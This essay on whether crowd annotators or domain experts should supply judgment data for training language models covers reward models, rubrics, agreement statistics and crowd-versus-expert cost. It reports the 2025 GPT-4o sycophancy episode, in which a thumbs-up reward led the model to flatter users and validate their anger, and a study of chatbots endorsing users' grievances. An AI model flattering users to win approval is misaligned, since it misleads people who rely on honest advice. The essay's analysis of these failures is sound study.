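# Crowd Annotators and Domain Experts as Sources of Tacit-Judgment Data for Training Language Models

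## What tacit judgments are and how they enter post-training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then adjust the model so that its responses are useful to the people who ask for them. They can check some of what they want by machine, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. They have no such check for good prose, sound legal advice or promising research ideas, so they depend on people who can recognise quality. Much of that recognition is tacit judgment, meaning an assessment that a skilled person can make more reliably than they can explain. Developers look for it in crowd annotators and domain experts. Crowd annotators are people without proven skill in the subject, either hired in large numbers to label data or users whose votes a company collects. Domain experts have professional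 training or long practice in the subject.

A small example from creative writing illustrates the difficulty. Three trained writers edited the same machine-written paragraph, which contained the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". All three marked the phrase. One called it a cliché and cut it to a plain statement that the numbers stared back. Another also called it a cliché but replaced it with a wilder image. The third classed it as unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Later in the paragraph, two of them objected to "an unsettling sense of mystery", again for different reasons, and the other left it alone.

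The case comes from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), for which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers with formal training to edit 1,057 such paragraphs. The prompt already included instructions to be original and avoid clichés. Some of the failure is due to the limits of the 2024 models, which are long out of date. But "avoid clichés" is also a weak rule, because it only helps someone who can already tell a cliché from a good plain phrase.

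Eight writers in a pilot labelled their edits freely and produced 50 categories, which the researchers merged into seven. Over the 8,035 edits that followed, the writers chose "other" ten times. So experts can name the kinds of fault fairly completely, although "awkward word choice and phrasing", which took 28% of the edits, is broad enough to cover nearly anything. How they spot the next instance is harder to write down.

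### Knowing more than one can say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi argues that people recognise a whole, such as a face or a disease, by relying on many particulars without attending to them. If they attend to the particulars instead, they tend to stop recognising the whole, much as a word loses its meaning when repeated twenty times.

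Anyone collecting such judgments may therefore disturb them by asking experts to list what they notice, although Polanyi allowed that analysis can recover some elements of a skill and that this helps in teaching it. Definitions also eventually rely on pointing at instances, and the learner has to work out alone what the instances are meant to show. A model trained on labelled examples is in a similar position, because it has to infer from the examples what the labels refer to.

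Tacit judgment sits between checkable fact and personal taste, and one piece of work can involve all three. In a letter of legal advice, anyone with a database can check whether the cited case exists. Deciding whether the advice is wise for this client takes a lawyer's judgment. Whether the client would prefer bullet points is a matter of taste, with no wrong answer. In practice, judgment differs from taste because it depends on skill, so trained people should agree with one another more than chance would predict, and novices should be able to improve.

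That test is hard to apply because there is often no independent standard to check the experts against. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, a study of how practising lawyers assess legal work, note that a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win because the law favours its side, so the outcome of a case is not a reliable measure of the brief's quality. Agreement among experts is then most of the evidence available, though people can also agree because they follow the same fashion.

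### Three uses of human judgment in training

After pretraining, a model already has a great deal of knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but it has not learned to stop there and goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

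The simplest remedy is to train the model to imitate people. They write good responses or correct bad ones, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of the resulting texts. An expert can pass on a tacit standard this way by writing responses that meet it, without having to explain it. This requires that the expert be able to meet the standard, and many people who can tell good work from bad cannot produce good work on demand.

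Choosing is easier than producing, which is the appeal of preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The label can come from a direct choice or from an edit. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) takes 1,282 machine-written passages with the writers' edited versions, counts each edited version as the winner, and uses the pairs to train reward models for writing quality. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to give any response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B:

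P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the equivalent form exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)); dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) turns it into the one above. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it.

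Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A one point above B and the annotator picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, using the same formula.

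The formula assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality, which matters for expert work. Suppose 73% of annotators choose A over B. The fitted gap is 1 whether every annotator leans mildly towards A or 73% are certain of A and the rest are certain of B. If the 27% who chose B happen to be the only lawyers in the pool, the reward model learns to give a higher score to the answer that the lawyers reject, and no one could tell this from the scores.

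Reinforcement learning then uses a reward to train the model. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a few thousand human judgments can influence a very large number of responses, and errors in the reward affect just as many.

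Instead of a reward model, the reward can come from automatic checks of the answer, as in mathematics and coding, or from rubrics (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model grader (a language model prompted to judge responses) uses to score a response. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric-based reinforcement learning as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. That is an impression from the research literature, and the large companies disclose little about how they train their models.

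### How a rubric becomes a number

In their survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, separate rubrics by how finely they cut. A holistic rubric asks for one overall verdict. An analytic rubric asks for a score on each of several dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy. An atomic rubric breaks everything into yes-or-no items. With yes-or-no items the usual score is:

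score = weights earned / total positive weight

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for an email about a contract: 5 points for identifying the clause that governs the dispute, 3 for stating the deadline, 2 for language the client can follow, and minus 4 for citing a case that does not exist. The score is the point total divided by 10, the maximum possible. An email that identifies the clause and states the deadline, but in language the client can't follow, gets 8 points and scores 0.8. If it also cites a nonexistent case, it gets 4 points and scores 0.4. Penalties can exceed the points earned, so the designer has to decide whether scores can go below zero.

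Adding up the scores makes the strong assumption that the criteria are independent of each other. An email that misses the governing clause but does the other two things well scores 0.5, though a partner at a law firm would probably throw it away. Chen and colleagues list this independence among the defining properties of a rubric. On Polanyi's account, a tacit judgment can't be divided into independent parts, because the particulars get their meaning from the whole. Yang and colleagues raise the same worry about legal work, where persuasive force and strategic judgment are easier to recognise than to list in advance. Still, unlike with a bare preference, anyone can read a rubric, argue with it and see which criterion a response failed. How much a good rubric loses is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot by field.

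### Measuring agreement

Before using anyone's judgments as a standard, it helps to know whether a second skilled person would have given the same ones. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Taken raw, it flatters them, since two people tossing coins over preference pairs would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

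An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater uses each verdict, because that determines how often they would agree by chance. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, when chance gives 50%, have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, meaning they have covered 40% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. If the same raters instead mark single responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and each accepts 80% of them, they would agree by chance on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The same 70% agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.06.

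Raw agreement rates among experts are often modest. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched the majority choice of their colleagues in 66.2% of comparisons, though they mostly saw different samples of text at each level of quality, which may have lowered the figure. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Their estimated agreement started at 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% for judgments that the researchers still held with strong confidence after discussing them in pairs, and to 77% once the team also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. The 77% figure therefore applies to proposals that differ clearly in quality, not to research proposals in general.

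Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong. If most of them favour the longer of two answers regardless of what the answers say, agreement will be high because they share a bias, meaning they err in the same direction. Hiring more annotators with the same bias does not average the error out.

### From hired hands to professionals

The people supplying these judgments have changed as the models have improved. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, learned from general contractors, and chat products later added votes from their users. Both sources remain in use, but an annotator without legal training can give only limited help in choosing between two briefs that both look competent. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes crowd workers as fast, cheap and variable in quality, and domain experts as good, expensive and scarce.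 Data companies now sell access to experts. Of the 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, 40 came through one such company, Snorkel AI.

Hiring experts does not settle whose standard the model should meet. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, partly with a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial liked the result, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between these two standards, and it sided with the users and launched the update. It then found that the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing the update within days. It later called the launch the wrong decision. The episode is not a clean test of experts against a crowd, because the testers had not identified sycophancy as the fault and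 several other changes may have contributed to it.

The other question is how to get a chosen standard out of people's heads. Interviewing experts is the natural method, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares it with observing what experts do. The study used records of school mathematics tutoring in which a pupil makes a mistake and novice and expert tutors reply. GPT-4o read examples and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices recruited on Prolific, roughly 90 to a group, then wrote their own replies to pupils' mistakes. Some were given these steps, and others a three-step framework from earlier interviews with expert tutors. Those given the steps drawn from the experts' behaviour came closer to expert scores.

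GPT-4o also rated the replies, so the ratings were not fully independent, although experienced tutors rated 40 of the study's responses as a check. The interviews were represented only by a single framework from one earlier project. The experiment shows that those experts did things their framework left out, and better interview questions might have recovered some of those things.

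## Deciding whose judgment the model should learn

Whether to hire a crowd or a few experts depends first on what the model is supposed to get right. Users are the authority on what they like, so someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story knows better than any critic whether they enjoyed it. A profession is the authority on its own standards, and someone who asks a chatbot to check a will may be happy with an answer that would fail in court. Neither a user's satisfaction nor a lawyer's training settles whether the chatbot should argue for or against euthanasia. The public should have a say in contested values like these, because the same chatbot talks to millions of people who disagree about them.

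In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, in which case the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose, or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a legislature does, so that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act on it even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

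This choice determines much of the practical design. A developer that wants to extend its own judgment should pick annotators who agree with it. One that wants evidence about a fact should pick people who know the subject, and can treat their agreement as a good sign. One that wants the public's verdict should pick people at random and shouldn't worry if they disagree, since their disagreement is part of what it wants to record.

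Professional standards fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Whether a legal brief is persuasive is neither a fact like a safe dose nor something a public poll can settle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats annotators' choices as data about the standards that go with a role, and those standards as the real target of training. On that view, a lawyer who picks brief A is making a fallible judgment about how well it meets the standards of legal writing, and another lawyer can dispute that judgment.

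### A test for sorting tasks

A useful test is to imagine a user who is happy with a response and ask who could show them that it was bad.

- If nobody could, the user is the authority.
- If a practitioner could, by pointing to something in the response that the user had no way of noticing, the profession is the authority.
- If other people could object, but only by appealing to values that informed people go on disputing, the public has a claim.

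The test works better on parts of a response than on the whole. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about morphine for his dying mother. Palliative care doctors should judge the advice on dosage, but he is the best judge of whether the reply was too long or too cold. The public should decide, within the law, whether a chatbot should bring up assisted dying when nobody has asked. Coyne recommends splitting the work this way, with separate annotators, instructions and checks for each quality. That costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh tone against dosage advice. Annotators who give a single overall rating also make that decision, but they make it privately.

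Coyne also gives the developer some say, mainly on style, because the company owns the product and is responsible for it. This is reasonable as long as the company admits that it is using its own judgment. Otherwise it can present its preferences as the verdict of experts or the public, and appear to hand them responsibility that it has kept.

### Where trained writers and general readers part

The choice of group matters mainly when the groups disagree; otherwise, a developer could hire the cheapest. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether they agree about literary prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each writer received 20 passages by a well-known author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what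 to write about, then wrote an imitation of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from the recruitment platform Prolific then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments, half on overall quality and half on closeness to the author's style. The table gives each group's odds ratio, where a figure above 1 favours the AI, and in brackets the share of comparisons the AI excerpt won.

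| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make the preference for human writing look stronger than it was. Each ratio divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human excerpt wins. Because one of the two always wins, the ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to odds of about 0.36 to 1, which means that the AI excerpt won about 27% of the time. That is still a clear preference for the human writers, but much weaker than the eightfold preference that the paper describes.

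The general readers and the writers disagreed about the quality of the prompted models' prose. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have learned to score the AI excerpts slightly above the human ones, while one trained on the writers' choices would have learned to score them well below. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, though by different margins. How much the choice of annotators matters therefore depends partly on which texts the developer shows them.

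The trained writers seem to have reacted to habits in AI text that general readers mostly didn't mind. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers chose a prompted excerpt less often the more confidently Pangram flagged it, and this pattern was much weaker among general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect, so most of it remains unexplained. The conditions differed in more than fine-tuning, since the prompted one used 50 authors and three models and the fine-tuned one used 30 authors and one model. All three models are now old, and newer ones may have different habits.

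General readers did not share a standard of their own. Their agreement on quality, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.08 for the prompted excerpts and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that the trained writers and an earlier group of 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers often praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The trained writers quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's voice. Two of them faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

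A company that sells light reading could reasonably go with the 57%, since its customers have to enjoy the text. For a tool that helps people write literary fiction, training on the same votes would favor ease of reading over voice. Readers who don't know how Wallace wrote can't judge how close a text is to his style, however much they like it.

### When the user can't see the problem

A reader who is disappointed by a book can stop reading it, but someone seeking emotional support can like a response without noticing that it does something they would want to know about. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

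Their scoring scheme covers nine behaviours in three groups. Soothe covers comfort, such as acknowledging and calming the person's feelings. Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction or gently questioning their moral judgment. Endorse covers agreeing with the person's account of why something happened, agreeing with their judgment of other people, or intensifying the emotion. Suppose someone writes that their sister missed their birthday because she has always resented them. "That must hurt" soothes, "could she have been overwhelmed at work?" reframes, and "she clearly resents you" endorses. Raters mark whether each behaviour is present and, if so, rate its strength from 1 to 4.

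Two model graders scored 8,930 of the responses. Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend persona also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona did the reverse. These shifts were modest, and the friend and therapist personas differed by about 0.3 standard deviations on Endorse.

Chi and colleagues then asked two annotators from their university's professional counselling programme to score 60 responses, and 94 American adults on Prolific to score a pool of 90 that included those 60. About three lay raters saw each response. Both trained annotators marked an Endorse behaviour as present in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters who saw the response caught it in 18 of them. Lay raters did better on Soothe, catching 86% of cases. They were using a simplified version of the same scheme, so they missed endorsement that they had been asked to look for.

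The lay raters found the default, friend and therapist responses about equally helpful, rating them 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the ratings don't show a preference for the friend responses, which were more endorsing. For someone collecting preference pairs, the greater risk is therefore that the crowd's votes will contain almost no information about endorsement, rather than that they will favour it. If something else in training pushes the model towards endorsement, these votes won't counteract it.

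The evidence that the experts were right is weaker. Their kappa on Endorse was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 on Soothe. The study counted only the cases that both experts marked, which probably excluded the hardest ones and so makes the lay raters' misses more informative, but there were only 30 cases. The study also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and agreeing with someone whom others have treated badly may be right. The lay raters were reading about other people's troubles, and someone in distress might like the endorsing friend much more than a bystander does.

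### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety, popularity with users and compliance with the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. The new signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

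A small change in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training start to favour flattery, even if nobody decided that it should. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and two points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1). At 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead.

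When OpenAI sided with its trial users over its uneasy testers, its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The testers' only contrary evidence was their subjective impression. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly exact description of the problem and gave it too little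 weight.

OpenAI calls these testers experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, so their expertise was in applying the company's own standard intuitively. A psychologist might have objected to different things. The episode supports listening to people who know a standard well, but it is little evidence either way on whether OpenAI needed clinicians.

It also shows that a thumbs-up is a narrow measure of what users want. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measuring return visits would not have revealed the problem either, since four employees told reporters that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily. Asking the same users a month later what they thought of the advice might have revealed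 some of the problem without any experts.

### What a small panel would miss

Experts miss views on contested values that a broad crowd can supply. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about values or controversies, and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile.

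The models' rankings depended on who was rating them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven in Africa, and a third fell four in the United States. This was partly because people in different places ask about different things. But preferences also differed within groups of people who had asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

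Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from representative British and American samples, had each group pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited the rest. Smaller groups picked a worse model more often. In the American data, groups of 100 men chose models that served the population worse than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. The choices of groups of 100 white participants appeared to be slightly better for the population on average but left non-white participants worse off, which an average score would not have shown. A panel of a few experts resembles the smallest of these groups, except that its members aren't chosen at random. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown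 with three others, so no panel could have found a model that suited most people.

PRISM covers 75 countries, but all the participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of values from several countries, criticises it on these grounds. PRISM's model rankings are also obsolete, because the models are from 2023.

A larger project at Meta found that even a good sample of people can fail to reveal their values when the answers they choose from cover too narrow a range. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. The researchers had generated these answers with a language model and selected them by hand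 to reflect different values. They scored values on two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country spread widely across both scales. The English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, in a region that covered only 41% of the human scores.

That figure probably overstates the gap somewhat. The main analysis left out every choice in which a participant preferred an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model to the hand-picked ones, so it dropped some of the evidence that people were content with the answers models already gave. A language model placed the models' answers on the scales, and it was right 80–91% of the time on the hand-labelled answers.

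Zhang and colleagues illustrate the practical problem for data collection with the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers offered are secular, the believer picks the best of them, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned traditional. When they asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. In their training experiments, models learned to follow a given set of values far better from the more varied answers, although the preferences came from a model grader rather than people.

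They used the varied method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinions differ on each one.

A few bereavement counsellors could judge whether a reply to the grieving user was kind and safe, but not how many people in Brazil or India would want it to mention God. If they had all trained in one secular tradition, they might not have noticed that the religious answer was missing. A hired crowd doesn't automatically supply this knowledge either. CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), from a technology-responsibility centre at Brown University, points out that companies often screen annotators for agreeable preferences and then tell them what "helpful" or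 "harmless" should mean. As Coyne notes, the team behind InstructGPT said openly that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences, and it screened out many applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Such screening can be a sensible way to extend a developer's judgment, but it removes the people a developer would need to hear from to learn the public's view.

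Developers can also ask the public about the rules rather than the responses. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where they did not. In related work, OpenAI had participants rank responses and then rate six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and let them add their own criteria. This records what people care about more directly than a choice between two responses does. But OpenAI still decided which of the public's disagreements to act on, so the participants' role was mainly advisory.

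### Whether expert taste is only the taste of a class

One objection to relying on experts is that, in matters of taste, "expert" just means a member of a small and privileged group. The fiction study offers some support for this. Its writers were between 25 and 35, all lived in the United States, and nearly all had come through similar programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how such programmes moved from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s, and linked these slogans to changing ideas about class, gender and identity. The writers' agreement with one another may therefore reflect a shared fashion rather than skill.

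Part of the reply is that the writers judged the text without knowing who had written it. Once fine-tuning had removed the habits they disliked, they preferred the machine's work to their peers', which loyalty to their class of writers would not explain. This doesn't refute the objection, because they may still have been responding to features that only their schooling had taught them to value. In later interviews, one writer worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and said they might have chosen the easier piece over the more distinctive one. Even people trained in a standard don't always apply it, so their choices shouldn't be treated as a pure sample of it.

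The general readers weren't neutral either, so replacing the writers with them would have swapped one group's taste for another's. They all had college degrees, were born in Britain or the United States, and earned about $15 an hour for comparing excerpts they had not chosen to read.

A standard that comes from a small class can still be the one a user wants. Someone who hopes to publish a story in a literary magazine has to satisfy editors, many of whom trained in these programmes, so feedback based on the average reader's taste would serve them badly. The objection holds when a company uses the same judgments to train a general chatbot in "good writing" for everyone, including people who wanted a plain and cheerful story.

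It also has more force in some fields than in others. Courts and clients test a lawyer's advice, however imperfectly. Counsellors are suspicious of endorsement because of psychological theory, which a study that followed users over time could check. Literary taste has no comparable outside test, so recruiting from several traditions and recording which ones matters more there. The fiction study included only American residents because of tax rules and a university payment system that could not pay people abroad without American tax numbers.

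## Working out whether a crowd can stand in for experts

Even where a profession sets the standard, it can make sense to hire crowd annotators. They cost less, and the average of several rough judgments is often more accurate than a single careful one. The number of annotators needed to match one expert depends on how much of their error is shared rather than individual.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

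Suppose annotators give a quality score to a legal memo. Take the memo's true quality to be the average score that a very large and varied panel of lawyers would give it. One annotator's score is then:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error pushes everyone in the group the same way on that memo, for instance because they all like long answers. The individual error differs from person to person and averages zero. Someone was tired, or misread a clause. Averaging the scores of n annotators leaves the shared error as it was, while the individual errors partly cancel. If they are independent and each has variance V, their sum has variance nV. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves V/n. With S for the average squared size of the shared error, this gives:

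expected squared error of the average = S + V/n

In this illustration with invented numbers, crowd annotators have individual noise (V) of 1.0 and shared error (S) of 0.20. Experts have V of 0.5 and S of 0.05. Experts share some error because lawyers from the same few schools pick up the same habits. A crowd judgment costs $1.50 and an expert judgment $25.

| Experts | Their squared error | Crowd annotators needed to match them | Cost of experts | Cost of crowd |
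|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 3 | $25 | $4.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 10 | $50 | $15 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 60 | $75 | $90 |
| 4 | 0.175 | no number is enough | $100 | – |

Three crowd annotators have an error of 0.20 + 1.0/3, or 0.53, slightly better than one expert. It takes ten crowd annotators to match two experts and 60 to match three, at which point the crowd costs more than the experts. No crowd can match four experts, because its error stays above 0.20 however large it gets.

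A crowd can match a panel of experts only if the panel has fewer members than the experts' noise divided by the difference between the crowd's shared error and the experts' shared error. Here that limit is 0.5/0.15, or 3.3. It doesn't depend on the crowd's noise. If a better interface halved that noise, thirty crowd annotators would match three experts for $45, but no crowd could match four. Halving the crowd's shared error instead would let a large enough crowd match nine.

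It is worth looking first for errors that annotators share, and some of these are easy to fix. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that vague instructions can lead annotators to evaluate a slightly different task from the one intended. Rewriting the instructions helps with that, but not with errors annotators make because they don't know any law.

A real project has to estimate these quantities from a pilot in which several crowd annotators and several experts score the same items. The spread of each group's scores on an item gives that group's noise. The squared gap between the two groups' averages, minus the amount expected from noise alone, shows how far apart their standards are. Calling that gap the crowd's error assumes that the experts are right. A constant gap is harmless if the project only needs comparisons, since a crowd that scores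 everything one point too high still ranks responses correctly.

The table probably overstates how much noise matters for training, because a reward model partly averages it out. If the model learns from 50,000 pairs with one crowd vote each, one person's mistake has little effect, since thousands of similar pairs outweigh it. But if annotators generally prefer long answers, that preference appears throughout the data, and the model learns it.

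### Majority votes and reliability weights

With preference pairs, annotators vote instead of giving scores, and pooling their votes can make the labels less accurate. If nine annotators err independently and each picks the better response 65% of the time, their majority is right 83% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 38% of the time.

A crowd's accuracy can plausibly fall below 50% when the target is a professional standard. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' fiction study, 57% of general readers and 27% of trained writers chose the prompted models' prose. If the two groups' choices were otherwise unrelated, a reader would match a writer 47% of the time (0.57 × 0.27 + 0.43 × 0.73), and polling more readers would bring the labels no closer to the writers' judgments.

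Average accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, and 25% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse answer is longer and sounds more assured. Their overall accuracy is again 65%. But a majority of nine now gets only 77% of pairs right, and a crowd of any size can't exceed 80%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the misleading pairs. The agreement rate can't be used to identify those pairs either, because annotators agree with each other equally often on the easy pairs and the misleading ones.

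Many projects weight annotators by reliability instead of counting every vote equally. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no answer key. It starts with the majority vote as the provisional answer to each item. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each provisional answer, and uses those rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to annotators with better records. These two steps repeat until the answers stop changing. In the simplest case, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% annotator outweighs five 60% annotators.

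Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability works well against people who click at random. It can't remove a bias that most annotators share, because it measures reliability by closeness to the consensus. Suppose seven of nine annotators favour the longer answer and two judge the answers on the law. The seven determine the consensus in the first round, so the two look unreliable wherever the longer answer is worse, and in the next round they count for less than they did in a plain vote. Mixing in items that experts have already labelled provides an outside standard, which helps to find skilled people in the crowd if there are any.

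### How close crowds have come to experts

In the best-known evidence for crowds, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to do five language tasks that already had expert labels (*Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, 2008). One task was to rate how strongly news headlines expressed emotions such as fear and joy. On average, four workers matched one expert. That is close to the first row of the table, but nearly any fluent reader can tell that a headline is frightening, so the crowd had little professional standard to meet.

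Crowds are much worse at judging how well someone has comforted a stranger, though the task looks similar. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal trouble and another responds. The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each. Each dataset had its own scoring framework, and the frameworks had 21 questions in total. Three communication specialists, who were also co-authors of the paper, scored each conversation on every question in its framework. The researchers compared the specialists' scores with those of crowd annotators and language models. The models were given three examples with expert scores for each dataset.

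They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Agreement with the median expert score was 0.33 for the crowd's average score and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The gap varied a lot by question, as this selection shows.

| Question | Pairs of experts | Crowd and experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro and experts |
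|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply express warmth or concern? | 0.35–0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Is the reply relevant? | 0.44–0.58 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
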